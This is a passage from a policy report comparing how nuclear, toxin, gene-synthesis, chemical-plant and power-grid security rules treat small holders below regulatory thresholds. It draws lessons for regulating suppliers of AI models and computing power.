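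In 2016 GAO recommended adding Category 3 to the registry and making sellers verify Category 3 licences. The commissioners ordered a new evaluation, for which the staff assessed the threat, the vulnerability of the sources and the consequences of an attack. In 2017 the staff concluded that the data did not support additional security and accountability controls for Category 3 sources under specific licences, but they recommended changing the application rules to stop fictitious companies from obtaining licences. The commissioners did not respond until December 2021, when they agreed to leave Category 3 out of the registry but ordered a rule that would make sellers check licences.

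The staff finished the draft a year later, ahead of schedule. Dorman (2022), in *Proposed Rule*, the paper in which the NRC's executive director for operations sent it to the commissioners, describes three main changes:

- An applicant would have to demonstrate that it would use the material as stated, for example by installing safety and security equipment before it got the licence.
- Anyone transferring a Category 3 quantity would have to verify the buyer's licence, through the online system or with the authority that issued it, no more than seven days beforehand.
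- Manufacturers could no longer supply devices containing Category 3 quantities to holders with only a general licence.

The last change followed from the second because a general licensee has no individual licence document for a seller to verify. Companies that already had such devices could keep using them under their general licences. In an emergency, a seller could accept the buyer's word but would have to confirm it by the end of the next business day.

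The draft was far from an equivalent standard, as it would not have required Category 3 holders to fit alarms, fingerprint their staff or plan with the police. Its main security duty would have applied at the point of sale and taken a seller a few minutes online or by telephone, which is one reason it could be a template for companies that supply AI models or computing power.

The staff estimated that the rule would have a net cost of about $23.1 million. It could not put a dollar value on preventing a fraudulent purchase, so it recommended the rule based on what it called qualitative factors. That left the draft open to criticism from anyone who wanted the benefits quantified.

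### The vote

The NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (2024) lists four votes. Christopher Hanson, the chair, approved the draft in March 2023, and Bradley Crowell approved it in May. David Wright and Annie Caputo voted in February 2024, and both approved some minor parts and disapproved the rest.

In *Rulemaking Issue Notation Vote Response Sheet*, Crowell wrote that the draft appropriately addressed existing vulnerabilities, including those GAO had found in 2016 and 2022. He rejected the Low Level Waste Forum's request to also require specific licences for Category 3 devices already in use under general licences. He noted that there were relatively few of these devices and that their owners already had to register every year.

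Wright (2024), in *Rulemaking Issue Notation Vote Response Sheet*, found "no evidence of any threat, vulnerability, or consequence" that would justify the new measures. He quoted the staff's own statement that the existing framework gave reasonable assurance of adequate protection. In his view, if protection was already adequate, no benefit offset the burden on thousands of licensees, the states and the NRC.

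Caputo made the fullest case against the draft in *Comments of Commissioner Caputo on SECY-22-0112*. She objected that it would affect more than 4,000 licensees with no quantified gain in safety or security. The staff's 2017 assessment had found that the threat had not changed significantly since 1975, and the NRC's incident database showed only one report involving a Category 3 source between January 2017 and February 2024. A government task force on source security had repeatedly endorsed starting enhanced protection at Category 2. She thought the GAO investigations had found isolated failures to follow the rules and no problem with the rules themselves. She also faulted the staff for not properly analysing whether the change would impose new requirements on certain existing licensees, which can trigger a separate cost-benefit test.

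The commissioners split two to two, so the main provisions could not pass. In March 2024 the Commission said it could not reach a decision, and the NRC dropped the rulemaking on 2 April (Federal Register 2024). A vendor could therefore still sell a Category 3 source to a buyer on the basis of a copied licence. The agency said it would look for another way to make the two minor changes that Wright and Caputo had accepted, which concerned oral confirmations and an obsolete method of checking licences.

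### Were the opponents right?

Caputo's description of the GAO findings fits the 2015 investigation, in which a reviewer failed to follow procedure, but not the one from 2022. The vendors in the 2022 test complied with the rules and still sold dangerous material to a company that did not exist, which shows a clear problem with the rules. It is therefore hard to accept Wright's claim that there was no evidence of a vulnerability. His point about the threat is stronger, because GAO did not identify any criminal who had used a forged licence to buy a Category 3 source.

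The count of one incident in seven years could mean that fraudulent purchases are rare or that they go unnoticed. An owner notices when something is stolen from a storeroom, but a vendor who sells to a fraudulent buyer has been paid and has paperwork for a completed sale, so may see nothing wrong. No one has to report anything, and Category 3 sources are not in the national registry, where an official might notice an odd buyer.

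The task force endorsed Category 2 as the point where enhanced physical protection should begin, which is a somewhat different question, since the draft would not have moved that threshold. Caputo also quoted the task force's August 2022 report, which found no significant gaps "that are not already being addressed". The NRC was already working on the rule about licence checks by then, so that rule may have been one of the ways it was addressing the gaps.

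GAO and the NRC have a more basic disagreement about which harms should count. According to GAO, the NRC considers only prompt deaths and immediate health effects from radiation when it sets security requirements for a source. A dirty bomb, which uses ordinary explosives to scatter radioactive material, is unlikely to cause either, even with far more than a Category 3 quantity. But it would force people nearby to evacuate, and buildings would have to be cleaned up or demolished. In 2019, GAO found that a Category 3 dirty bomb could lead to hundreds of deaths from the evacuation and billions of dollars in costs. It recommended that the NRC take such effects into account, and the NRC disagreed.

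An accident at the University of Washington in May 2019 released about one curie of caesium-137, little more than a third of the Category 3 threshold. The clean-up and other costs came to $156 million, nearly seven times the NRC's estimate of the cost of the entire draft rule.

The earlier cost rule, Δp × H > C, clarifies the disagreement. If a dirty bomb made with a Category 3 source would do $1 billion of damage, the draft was worth its $23.1 million cost if it cut the chance of such an attack by about 2.3 percentage points over the period the estimate covers. At $5 billion, a cut of half a percentage point would be enough. If only prompt radiation deaths count, H is close to zero and no affordable rule could meet this test.

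A commissioner could accept GAO's figures for the damage and still vote no, because the check would stop only purchases made with false papers. It would not have prevented the Washington accident or a theft in Arizona in April 2019, when a technician took three iridium-192 devices from his own workplace. According to a court filing, he planned to release the material at a shopping mall. Police arrested him after a two-hour standoff. Someone who expects most thieves of radioactive material to be insiders like him could reasonably put Δp for licence checks well below half a point.

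The case for the check seems stronger than the case against it. Divided among 4,000 licensees, the cost comes to less than $6,000 each, even if they paid all of it. The NRC already had the verification system, and the vulnerability had remained after three investigations over 15 years. But supporters had no numerical estimate of how likely a fraudulent purchase was, which opponents wanted, and the draft offered only a verbal argument. One of the Commission's five seats was also vacant, so there was no fifth vote to break a tie, and a tie leaves the existing rule in place.

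### The 2026 proposals

In May 2025 President Trump ordered a wholesale revision of the NRC's regulations, and the agency has since published a series of proposals that would loosen rather than tighten security and licensing duties.

NRC's *Modernizing Requirements Relating to Physical Protection of Category 1 and Category 2* (2026), published in April, would relax Part 37 itself. The threshold stays at Category 2, but the holders above it would do less:

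| Duty under Part 37 | Now | Proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat background investigation for staff with unescorted access | Every 10 years | None |
| Security refresher training | Every year | Every 3 years |
| Coordination with local police | Every year | Every 3 years |
| Checking that Category 2 material is still there | Every week | No separate check |
| Continuous and backup communications | Required | No separate requirement |
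| Maintenance and testing programme for alarms and other equipment | Required | No separate requirement |
| Disabling a vehicle that carries a source | Removing the key is not enough | Removing the key is enough |

Holders would also still conduct training and coordinate with police after certain major changes at a site. They would still certify the official who decides which staff are trustworthy, but would no longer send the certificate to the NRC.

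Some of the NRC's reasons are persuasive. The rule on ignition keys dates from a time when a thief could start a vehicle without its key, and most modern vehicles have electronic keys that prevent this. Annual meetings with the police may add little if neither the building nor the alarm system has changed.

Other reasons are less convincing. The NRC says that reinvestigating staff every ten years has never led a licensee to withdraw anyone's access. But Part 37 is only 13 years old, so most of the people it covers can have been reinvestigated at most once, and some may have behaved better, or left, because they knew it was coming. The NRC also argues that weekly checks on Category 2 sources are unnecessary because workers handle many of these sources, such as those in devices that inspect welds, almost every day. That doesn't apply to sources that sit in storage for months, where an insider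 would have the most time before anyone noticed a loss. The argument against separate alarm tests is that the holder would notice a failure in normal operation and fix it, but a sensor that fails silently may go unnoticed until somebody breaks in.

The NRC asked the public about several of these points, including the pros and cons of ending reinvestigations and how often holders should coordinate with police. The American College of Radiology told the agency that some Part 37 duties are redundant in hospitals, which already have layers of on-site security and also answer to health departments, drug-enforcement officials and accreditation bodies. It said that in other industries, sources may move around and the risks are very different. Its argument supports lighter duties for hospitals, whereas the NRC has proposed them for every holder.

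Relaxing Part 37 would also narrow the gap between Category 2 and Category 3 holders, but without improving security at the Category 3 holders. A standard set to match the one for licensed holders would then cost less to meet, but it would also provide less protection.

The proposal was not final at the start of October 2026. A September timeline from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) listed 31 March 2027 as the date for the final rule.

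In May 2026 the NRC proposed a standard general licence, not yet final, that would let some holders register instead of applying for a specific licence. Unlike specific licensees, they would not have to ask the NRC for an amendment each time something changed, according to Morgan Lewis. Holders of a standard general licence from a state could also work in areas under NRC jurisdiction for up to 180 days without a specific licence. The NRC says the current requirements are out of line with radiological risk and create excessive administrative costs for both the regulator and licensees.

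This reverses the approach of the 2022 draft, which would have moved future buyers of certain devices from general licences to specific ones. Registration may be easier to fool, because a specific licence involves a review of the applicant, and such reviews stopped two of GAO's three fictitious firms in 2015. But registration puts holders on a list, which sellers might be able to check. The NRC has issued draft guidance on how officials should evaluate registrations, and much will depend on whether they investigate unknown firms before accepting their registrations. The agency has also asked how many specific licensees would switch.

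The same package would delete section 150.14, which requires holders of low-significance fissile material in states that do their own licensing to follow the federal protection rules in section 73.67. Those states would decide for themselves whether to require controlled access, intruder detection and an armed or unarmed response. The NRC relies on the forty-year record discussed earlier, but the small quantities are a better reason for confidence. A state may license fissile material only in amounts too small to form a critical mass, which for uranium-235 means no more than 350 grams, or 7% of a Category I quantity. The remaining worry is that a thief could collect material from several sites. That would be a national problem, and no single state would necessarily notice the pattern.

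In June the NRC proposed a much larger revision of its security rules for reactors and fissile material. NRC (2026) describes a shift from detailed requirements to performance goals, with net savings of $561 million to $1.01 billion over 30 years, depending on the discount rate. Nearly all of the savings would go to industry. The agency's summary of costs and benefits does not quantify any change in the risk of theft or sabotage. In 2024 the lack of a figure for security benefits had helped to defeat a rule that would have cost $23.1 million. Comments on the new proposal closed on 27 July, and it appears still to be pending, judging by ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data*, which in October called a different rule the first major change to reactor regulations that the NRC had finalised under the president's order.

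The exemption rule of 5 October 2026 is the furthest along. It would change the quantities that anyone may hold without a licence. The NRC published it both as a proposal and as a direct final rule, a form that agencies use when they expect no serious opposition and can withdraw if significant objections arrive. Comments are open until 4 November. National Law Review warns that even if the rule takes effect, licensees in states that do their own licensing cannot rely on it until their state changes its regulations or formally agrees not to enforce the old ones.

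## How do biological and chemical rules treat holders below the line?

Nuclear rules put most security duties on whoever keeps the material, so a small holder has few. Some American rules for biology and chemistry assign some duties to others. Anyone who sends a small amount of a dangerous toxin must check the recipient. For DNA made to order, the federal government has tried to act through the researchers who buy it. Industrial chemicals were under a different system from 2007 to 2023. Tens of thousands of sites reported their stocks, and officials decided which sites needed guarding.

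### Toxins: a duty on the sender

The United States keeps a list of select agents and toxins, the germs and poisons it considers most dangerous. Wilson Sonsini's *42 CFR 73*, a law firm's copy of the health department's rules, describes them as potentially a severe threat to public health, animal health or animal products. Anyone who wants to hold one must normally register with the Federal Select Agent Program, run by the health and agriculture departments. A registered laboratory needs a security plan, and the FBI checks the people who will have access. The worst agents, such as the Ebola virus and the anthrax bacterium, are classed as Tier 1. A laboratory that holds one of these must also assess each person's suitability before granting access, keep monitoring them afterwards, and put extra physical barriers around the agent.

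The rules set no minimum quantity for a virus or bacterium. Even a laboratory with one vial has to register, because a thief could grow more from it. Toxins do not reproduce, so the rules exclude small amounts. Each toxin has its own limit, which applies to the total that one lead researcher controls at any time. A researcher who stays below the limit does not have to register, undergo the FBI check or write a security plan.

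The Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ* explains that anyone, registered or not, who transfers an excluded amount must use due diligence to make sure the recipient has a legitimate need for it. The sender must also report suspicious activity and any known or suspected violation of federal law. The programme introduced the due diligence requirement because it feared somebody might stockpile a toxin through repeated small orders.

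Legitimate needs include genuine research and protective work, according to FindLaw's copy of the rules. The sender must record the recipient's name, institution and contact details, the toxin and total amount, and the recipient's claimed need. Officials can inspect these records without warning, according to CustomsMobile's copy.

The Federal Select Agent Program's *Select Toxin Guidance* discusses a recipient who uses up a first shipment and asks for another a week later, and it sets no waiting period. A sender who has grounds for suspicion must refuse the order and report it. Otherwise, the decision depends on whether the sender believes the recipient needs more so soon. A vendor that knows its customers' work could judge this quite well.

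A buyer could still spread small orders across several vendors, as GAO did with radioactive sources. The senders keep the records unless officials ask for them. Larger transfers between registered laboratories need government authorisation, which expires after 30 days, or immediately if the facts it was based on change.

The duty resembles the licence check that the NRC's commissioners failed to adopt for Category 3 radioactive sources, but a toxin buyer below the limit has no licence to verify, so the sender must judge whether the stated purpose is believable. A fraudulent buyer can invent a purpose more easily than fake an entry in a government database. However, the duty also covers buyers who are on no official list, and a genuine laboratory can meet it with little more than an email.

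The duty on senders does not protect against theft from a small holder, because it does not require the recipient to lock the toxin away. This gap is easier to accept for a toxin than for a virus, because a thief cannot grow more toxin from what was stolen.

### Gene synthesis: a condition on research money

Gene synthesis companies make DNA from a sequence the customer submits, which is the order of the chemical letters in the molecule, and send it by post. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces concern about misuse to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis, and describes the screening that followed as a series of reactive steps by companies and the federal government.

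A company that screens DNA orders compares the ordered sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and toxins, and checks who the customer is. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, have agreed to do both. An American provider outside the group can skip both without breaking any general screening law, although the select agent rules cover DNA that could itself produce a listed virus. According to Legis1 (2026), the Congressional Research Service reported in July that the select agent programme was the only federal law of its kind. The rest of American biosecurity depends on guidance and self-governance.

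ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, guidance from the health department's preparedness office, covers more than the companies that make DNA. It recommends that customers, providers and outside vendors verify each recipient of a sequence of concern and keep records of transfers. It also recommends that manufacturers of benchtop synthesisers build in sequence checks and verify their customers, because these machines let a laboratory make its own DNA without ordering from a provider.

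In April 2024 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) tried to use federal research funding, rather than a new law, to press DNA synthesis companies to screen orders. Its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) came from an executive order on AI. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* says that recipients of federal life-science funding would have to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop machines only from companies that followed the framework. According to a forum summary, *White House publishes framework for Nucleic Acid Screening*, providers would have to attest that they screen customers and sequences, report suspicious orders to the FBI, keep records and meet some basic information security requirements.

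This framework covered small providers as well as large ones, and its threshold depended on the source of the customer's funding. A university laboratory with a federal grant would have to use a provider that screened, but a company spending its investors' money could buy from any provider. A provider could therefore avoid screening by giving up federally funded customers, which would hurt a firm that sold mainly to universities far more than one that sold mainly to private companies.

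ARI's *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) contains proposals to narrow this gap. The advocacy group proposed applying the condition to entire organisations and to all federal research funding related to gene synthesis, so that more of the market would have a reason to screen. It also wanted Congress to write the requirement into law, since companies might not invest in screening if each new administration could change the rules.

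The framework's history supports that argument. President Trump revoked the executive order behind it in January 2025, and in May he ordered OSTP to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. That deadline passed in August 2025. In June 2026, the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) wrote that more than 400 days had passed since the May 2025 order and asked whether a new framework existed. The Congressional Research Service could not determine in July whether one did, and in September ASPR still stated on its web page that agencies would revise or replace the old one.

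A Senate bill would make the Secretary of Commerce require every gene synthesis provider to screen both orders and customers. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it on 29 January, according to Bergeson and Hutton's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) reports that life scientists, technologists, security experts and former White House officials called for similar rules in June, along with mandatory record-keeping.

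The British government published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would create binding duties for companies that supply DNA sequences of concern. The proposal needed approval from the European Parliament and the member states before it could take effect.

Gene synthesis is a good candidate for a law covering every provider, which would come close to an equivalent standard. Screening costs a small provider more per order, but a given sequence is just as dangerous whoever makes it, and a customer whom one provider turns away can try another. If each provider independently stops nine bad orders in ten, a buyer who tries ten providers has about a 65% chance that at least one fills the order. Reporting refused orders is therefore important, because it gives investigators a chance to stop the buyer before the tenth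 attempt.

The assumption of nine in ten may be too high. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported in 2024 that 36 of 38 providers had filled a test order that screening should have stopped. One kind of order cannot show how well the industry screens in general, but the result suggests that a duty to screen would achieve little without regular testing.

### Chemical plants: report first, guard later

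The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS), which took effect in 2007 under the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), had two thresholds. The first was a screening quantity for each of 322 "chemicals of interest", from common chemicals such as chlorine and propane to specialised ones such as arsine. Spaulding (2012), a DHS official, testified to Congress in *Statement for the Record* that the department considered the harm each chemical could do if somebody released it, stole it or tampered with a shipment. A site with at least the screening quantity of any listed chemical had to fill in an online survey called a Top-Screen.

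DHS then used the answers to decide whether the site was high-risk, which was the second threshold. It placed high-risk sites in four tiers, with Tier 1 the most dangerous. By June 2023 more than 45,000 sites had completed the survey, and 3,242 were high-risk, according to *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) Monthly Statistics* from CISA, the DHS agency that ran the programme by then.

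A high-risk site had to assess its weaknesses and write a security plan that met 18 performance standards, covering areas such as fences, access, staff checks and computer security. Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards* (2020) notes that higher tiers had to meet stricter versions of these standards, but that the law did not let DHS require any particular measure. A site could choose between a guard and a camera if either gave enough protection. Sites in Tiers 3 and 4 could also adopt measures that DHS prescribed instead of writing their own plan, which spared small holders some of the fixed cost of compliance.

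A site that completed the survey but was not high-risk had no further duties. A site holding less than the screening quantity did not have to report. DHS chose some of these quantities with small users in mind. It set the propane quantity at 60,000 pounds, its estimate of the most that customers such as restaurants and farms typically use, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Facility Security*. DHS said it might extend the screening to smaller sites later.

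The lower tiers also waited much longer for officials to approve their plans. The Congressional Research Service gives these figures for April 2014, seven years after the programme began:

| Tier | High-risk sites | Approved security plans | Approved plans as a share of sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 121 | 100 | 83% |
| 2 | 382 | 213 | 56% |
| 3 | 1,088 | 317 | 29% |
| 4 | 2,542 | 26 | 1% |

The shares are approximate because DHS still counted some approved plans from sites that had left the programme. Starting with the most dangerous sites was sensible, but it meant that officials had hardly begun to check compliance at more than half of the high-risk sites. By June 2023, DHS had approved plans at about 95% of the sites it covered.

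The method for assigning tiers was also flawed. In 2011 a new director drew attention to an error in the risk calculation, and the correction cut the number of Tier 1 sites from 219 to 102. GAO later found that DHS was ignoring the level of threat when it assigned tiers to sites at risk of theft, which were about 90% of the total.

### Did the hazard fall when sites left?

A site could escape the full duties by holding less. Spaulding told Congress in July 2012 that more than 1,800 sites had removed all their chemicals of interest and that more than 900 others had cut their stocks enough to stop being high-risk. By September, DHS (2012) put the combined total at more than 2,700. The department presented these exits as a success because they left fewer dangerous sites to attack.

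By July 2012, DHS had initially designated more than 7,800 sites as high-risk, and 4,425 were still in the programme. If all 2,700 sites had been among those first 7,800, their exits would account for about four-fifths of the decline. The Congressional Research Service lists other possible reasons for the decline, including mistaken filings and business decisions unrelated to security. CISA adds that some sites lost their high-risk status because the owner sold or closed them.

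The number of exits does not show where the chemicals went. A plant that switches to a harmless substitute removes the hazard from its premises and from the roads leading to them. Using a weaker concentration may also make theft less attractive. But the Congressional Research Service reports that experts have trouble comparing the safety of two industrial processes, and some critics of compulsory substitution worry about unexpected side effects.

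The effect of keeping a smaller stock is harder to assess. Suppose a plant uses 120 tonnes of a chemical a year and receives 20 tonnes every two months. If it switches to 5-tonne deliveries, the most that could escape from its tank falls by three-quarters, which makes people living beside the plant safer. But deliveries rise from 6 to 24 a year, which gives thieves more loads to target, although each is smaller. Whether the total risk falls depends on how well the haulier protects its lorries and how much of the chemical a thief needs.

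That uncertainty matters more because CFATS mostly dealt with the risk of theft. DHS had expected theft to be the main reason for regulating 38% of the sites, but by 2012 the figure was 87%. Keeping smaller stocks clearly helps when the danger is a large release near a town, but several small stocks could suit a thief almost as well as one large one, especially if none of their owners has to guard them.

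About two-thirds of the exits in Spaulding's figures were complete removals, which is fairly reassuring. But even in those cases, a factory might have stopped making a product and started buying it from another company that used the same chemical. DHS's other measures could not show whether the hazard had fallen or moved. In 2018 GAO found that a new performance measure did not capture how much the security measures DHS verified at inspections had reduced a site's vulnerability. The hazard probably fell at most of the sites that left, but there is no good estimate of how much of it moved elsewhere.

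DHS also had to trust what owners told it about their stocks. A 2019 House bill would have required the department to verify a site's information before moving the site to a lower tier.

### Sites that never reported, and sites the law exempted

Many sites with enough chemicals to require screening never appeared in the programme. On 17 April 2013 an explosion at the West Fertilizer Company in Texas killed 15 people. The company appeared to have more than the screening quantity of a chemical of interest and had told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) about its stocks under a separate safety programme. But it had not told DHS, which reportedly did not know what the site held.

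DHS then compared its records with the EPA's, consulted the Texas state chemist, and wrote to 3,468 sites that might have failed to report. About 1,500 replied that they had already reported, which shows that the two sets of records matched poorly. Another 857, roughly a quarter of those contacted, had since filed a survey or said they would, and 522 had not answered. DHS expected few of the late reporters to be high-risk, but it could not know until it saw their surveys.

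In testimony for GAO, Anderson (2019) recalled that more than 1,300 sites had told DHS by 2014 that they held ammonium nitrate, which is used in fertiliser and explosives, but state records showed that more sites had it. Some of the sites that didn't report may not have known about the rule. In one limited survey of community hospitals, only 56% of respondents knew about the reporting requirement.

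Congress created the largest gap by exempting drinking-water and wastewater plants. In 2019, DHS estimated that more than 9,700 of them would otherwise have been classed as high-risk, nearly three times the number of sites in the programme. The water industry argued that regulators could not sensibly shut down a plant that supplied a town's drinking water and fire hydrants. This is a good reason to remove the power to close such plants, but it does little to justify leaving their chemicals without a security standard. Congress could have applied the standard to these plants with a different penalty.

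### The end of the programme

The authority for CFATS was temporary, so Congress had to keep renewing it. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend it for two years, but Senator Rand Paul blocked quick passage in the Senate, according to Axios' *So long CFATS for now* (2023). The authority expired on 28 July. Murray, then CISA's head of chemical security, wrote in *Resilience in a Time of Uncertainty* that for the first time in 15 years the country had no regulatory programme of this kind.

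Every site dropped below the line on the same day, and CISA could no longer require surveys, inspect sites or enforce the security plans it had approved. Some sites still had duties under other laws. GAO's *Chemical Security* (2021) had found that at least 550 of 3,300 CFATS sites were also subject to other federal programmes, some of which had similar requirements. The remaining sites may have had no comparable federal duties.

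The programme had not returned by September 2026, when GAO published another review, also called *Chemical Security*. Owners now decide what security they need. CISA told GAO that it had not assessed the effects of the lapse, and it no longer kept the old inspection data in a form that GAO could rely on. There is therefore very little evidence about the effects of removing security duties from about 3,200 dangerous sites.

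CISA still offers training and guidance through a voluntary programme called ChemLock, but it has stopped most on-site assessments. Its active chemical security staff fell from 214 in September 2024 to 52 a year later. Company representatives told GAO that they no longer knew whom to call for help.

The companies and CISA officials most miss the vetting of staff against the government's terrorist watchlist, because a private company cannot search the list itself. DHS says the programme vetted about 500,000 people and found 13 on the list. The government spent about $500,000 a year on this for roughly eight years, or around $300,000 for each person it found. That figure leaves out the companies' own costs, and being on the list does not mean that someone was planning an attack. Still, the price was modest if even one of the 13 meant to cause a serious release.

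GAO recommended that CISA find a way to offer voluntary vetting. DHS refused, citing privacy, legal and resource problems. A voluntary scheme could also attract far more sites than the 3,200 that used the old scheme, so its cost would be hard to predict.

The industry's support for bringing back its regulator is partly self-interested, although the problem with the watchlist is real. The Congressional Research Service noted in 2020 that firms that had already paid for security could be at a disadvantage against newcomers that had not.

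### Who carries the duty

| Rule | Where the threshold lies | What applies just below it | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Select toxins | Amount that one lead researcher controls | Check and record the recipient's need, and report suspicions | The sender |
| Gene synthesis, 2024 framework | Whether federal research money is involved | Nothing under the framework | The funded customer, by choosing a provider that screens |
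| CFATS, until July 2023 | A screening quantity, then an assessment of risk | A report to DHS, if the site has the screening quantity | The owner of the site |

A duty on the sender can cover small recipients that officials don't know about, since they have to contact a sender to get the toxin, but its protection ends once the parcel arrives. A duty on a site's owner can last as long as the chemicals are there, but officials have to find the site first, and they need inspectors to check compliance. CFATS cost DHS about $70 million a year, or roughly $21,000 for each high-risk site. A duty on the customer costs the regulator little, but if the government imposes it through grants, it applies only to people who want the money.

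These duties could support each other. West Fertilizer's suppliers presumably knew what they had delivered, but CFATS relied on the company to report its own holdings. If suppliers had also had to report large deliveries, DHS might have learned about the site before it exploded, without inspecting every fertiliser retailer in Texas.

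## How do cybersecurity rules for power grids and defence suppliers reach small holders?

Power companies and defence suppliers have to protect computer systems and information, so their rules are the closest precedents for AI. An intruder can reach a power station's controls or an engineer's drawings from another continent, and may reach many at once, whereas a thief who wants chlorine must come to the plant. The rules for the North American grid impose a baseline duty on even the least important sites in the main network. American defence contracts base a supplier's duty on the information it holds, and each contractor must pass the duty on to its subcontractors.

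### High, medium and low impact

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes security standards for the grid. In the United States they become binding when the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. The early cybersecurity standards let each power company use its own method to decide which equipment was critical. Critical equipment had to meet the whole standard, and everything else was exempt.

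NERC's *Low Impact Criteria Review Report* (2022) describes how the fifth version of the standards replaced the earlier approach with common criteria and some protection for every system whose failure or misuse could affect the grid within 15 minutes. This expanded coverage from a fairly small number of devices to millions, so NERC rated systems as high, medium or low impact. High-impact systems are in control centres that direct equipment over a wide area. Medium-impact systems are in smaller control centres, major substations and large power plants. All others are low impact.

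The rating applies to each computer system, not to the whole site. A system that could shut down 1,500 megawatts (MW) of a power plant's generation is medium impact, while one that runs a single 20 MW generator in the same plant is low impact. The 1,500 MW figure is the average reserve that grid operators keep ready in case they suddenly lose a large source of power.

A plant with two 800 MW units on one control network is above the threshold because an intruder could shut down 1,600 MW. Many companies responded by splitting such networks, which put each half below the threshold, much as a hospital can avoid stricter rules by moving a radioactive source into another locked room. NERC reasonably counts this as a success, because an intruder in one half can no longer shut down both units. But lighter duties now apply to both halves, which would help an intruder who had a way into each.

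### What a low-impact site had to do

By 2022 a company with low-impact systems had five main duties:

- Remind staff regularly about good security practice.
- Limit physical access to people who need it.
- Limit electronic traffic in and out of the site to what is necessary.
- Have a tested plan for responding to an attack.
- Check laptops and memory sticks for malicious software before anyone connects them.

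FERC's *Revised Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-003-7* (2018) had clarified the third of these duties, but it still left a large gap. Companies had to verify anyone who dialled in over a telephone line, but not remote users who connected over a modern network.

The company could apply these measures to a whole site without listing every device. NERC feared that protecting millions of minor devices one by one would draw money and attention away from the important ones. These baseline duties were affordable for a small utility and much lighter than those for higher ratings.

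### Many minor sites at once

Losing one low-impact site seldom matters, because engineers design the grid to survive lightning strikes and broken generators. Losing several at once can be more serious. Four 400 MW plants would each be low impact, but together they supply 1,600 MW, more than the reserve on which the medium-impact threshold is based.

NERC's *Supply Chain Risk Assessment* (2019) reported that about 87% of the locations in a survey of 1,040 companies were low impact. More than half of the low-impact generation sites allowed outside firms, such as equipment vendors, to connect electronically. If several power companies let in the same vendor, an intruder who broke into that vendor might reach all of them. NERC concluded that an attacker who controlled many such sites could disrupt an entire interconnection, one of the large networks that make up the grid.

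About 63% of the companies had only low-impact sites, but they held 3% of the low-impact substations and 23% of the low-impact generation sites. The rest belonged to companies that also ran higher-impact sites. A rule aimed at small companies, or one that exempted large companies' low-impact sites, would therefore have missed most low-impact sites.

NERC had expected companies with higher-impact systems to extend their vendor checks to their low-impact sites, but only some of those surveyed planned to. Some companies with only low-impact sites said they would do nothing about vendor risk because no rule required it. NRECA's *Managing Cyber Supply Chain Risk*, a paper by two associations of small utilities, shows from interviews with nine of their members that small utilities can manage these risks in proportion to their size. The survey suggests, however, that regulators cannot count on all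 of them to do so.

In December 2020 a security firm revealed that attackers had compromised Orion, a widely used program for managing computer networks. Two months later, NERC's board ordered a review of the low-impact category. The reviewers decided that the ratings were right for individual systems and recommended extra duties for low-impact sites instead of moving any up a tier.

They gave priority to verifying remote users and detecting malicious traffic, since a stolen password or malicious software could let an attack spread between sites. They gave low priority to detecting break-ins because it would be expensive and a burglar at one substation should not gain control of the others. They also thought that requiring vendor checks before purchase at every low-impact site would cost too much to justify until NERC knew how well the checks worked at higher-rated sites.

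This is a less burdensome way to address aggregation than an equivalent standard. When the danger comes from connections between sites, a regulator can require controls on those connections and keep most other duties light. This approach would not work for a file that is dangerous on its own.

### From one vendor rule to three approved versions

The low-impact duties are in a standard called CIP-003, which now has three approved versions with different starting dates:

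| Version | Main change for low-impact sites | FERC approval | In force from |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIP-003-9 | Identify vendors' remote connections, be able to cut them off, and detect malicious traffic on them | March 2023 | 1 April 2026 |
| CIP-003-10 | Cover virtual systems, where several systems share one physical computer | March 2026 | 1 July 2028 |
| CIP-003-11 | Verify every remote user, protect login details in transit, and detect malicious traffic on all outside connections | March 2026 | 1 July 2029 |

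In October 2026 only the vendor rule is in force. FERC's *Order Approving Reliability Standard CIP-003-9* (2023) gave companies three years to comply because there were so many low-impact sites and the necessary equipment was in short supply. *CIP low impact from the ground up* (Folkerth, 2026), a guide from ReliabilityFirst, one of the grid's regional overseers, warns that the three years before CIP-003-11 takes effect may be tight for medium and large companies. Even so, nearly seven years will have passed between NERC's recommendation to verify remote users and the date that duty becomes binding. Low-impact assets are also rapidly becoming a larger part of the grid, according to ReliabilityFirst's *Cyber Security*.

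The official cost estimates are modest. For the vendor rule, FERC's *RD23-3 60-day notice (Issued)* (2023) estimated that 1,579 of the 1,592 companies under the standards would each need 60 hours to write a policy, at a total cost of $8.4 million, or about $5,300 each. For the latest version, FERC's *Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-003-11* (2026) estimated paperwork costs of $14,938 for each of 1,673 companies. It estimated that 406 small companies would also spend about $19,000 each to put the controls in place, bringing the total for each to $33,938.

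FERC did not estimate what larger companies would spend on the controls. If all 1,673 companies spent as much as a small one, the total would be about $57 million. The true total is probably higher because many of them own far more sites. Under the rule Δp × H > C, spending $57 million would be justified if the controls cut the chance of a $5 billion blackout by a little over one percentage point.

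FERC published no estimate of how much its rule would reduce risk, and neither had the NRC for its failed rule on Category 3 sources. One difference is that the electricity industry wanted FERC's rule. Trade associations that included public utilities and rural cooperatives asked FERC to approve it without changes. FERC also accepted that the harm from many minor sites could add up, without requiring an attack as proof.

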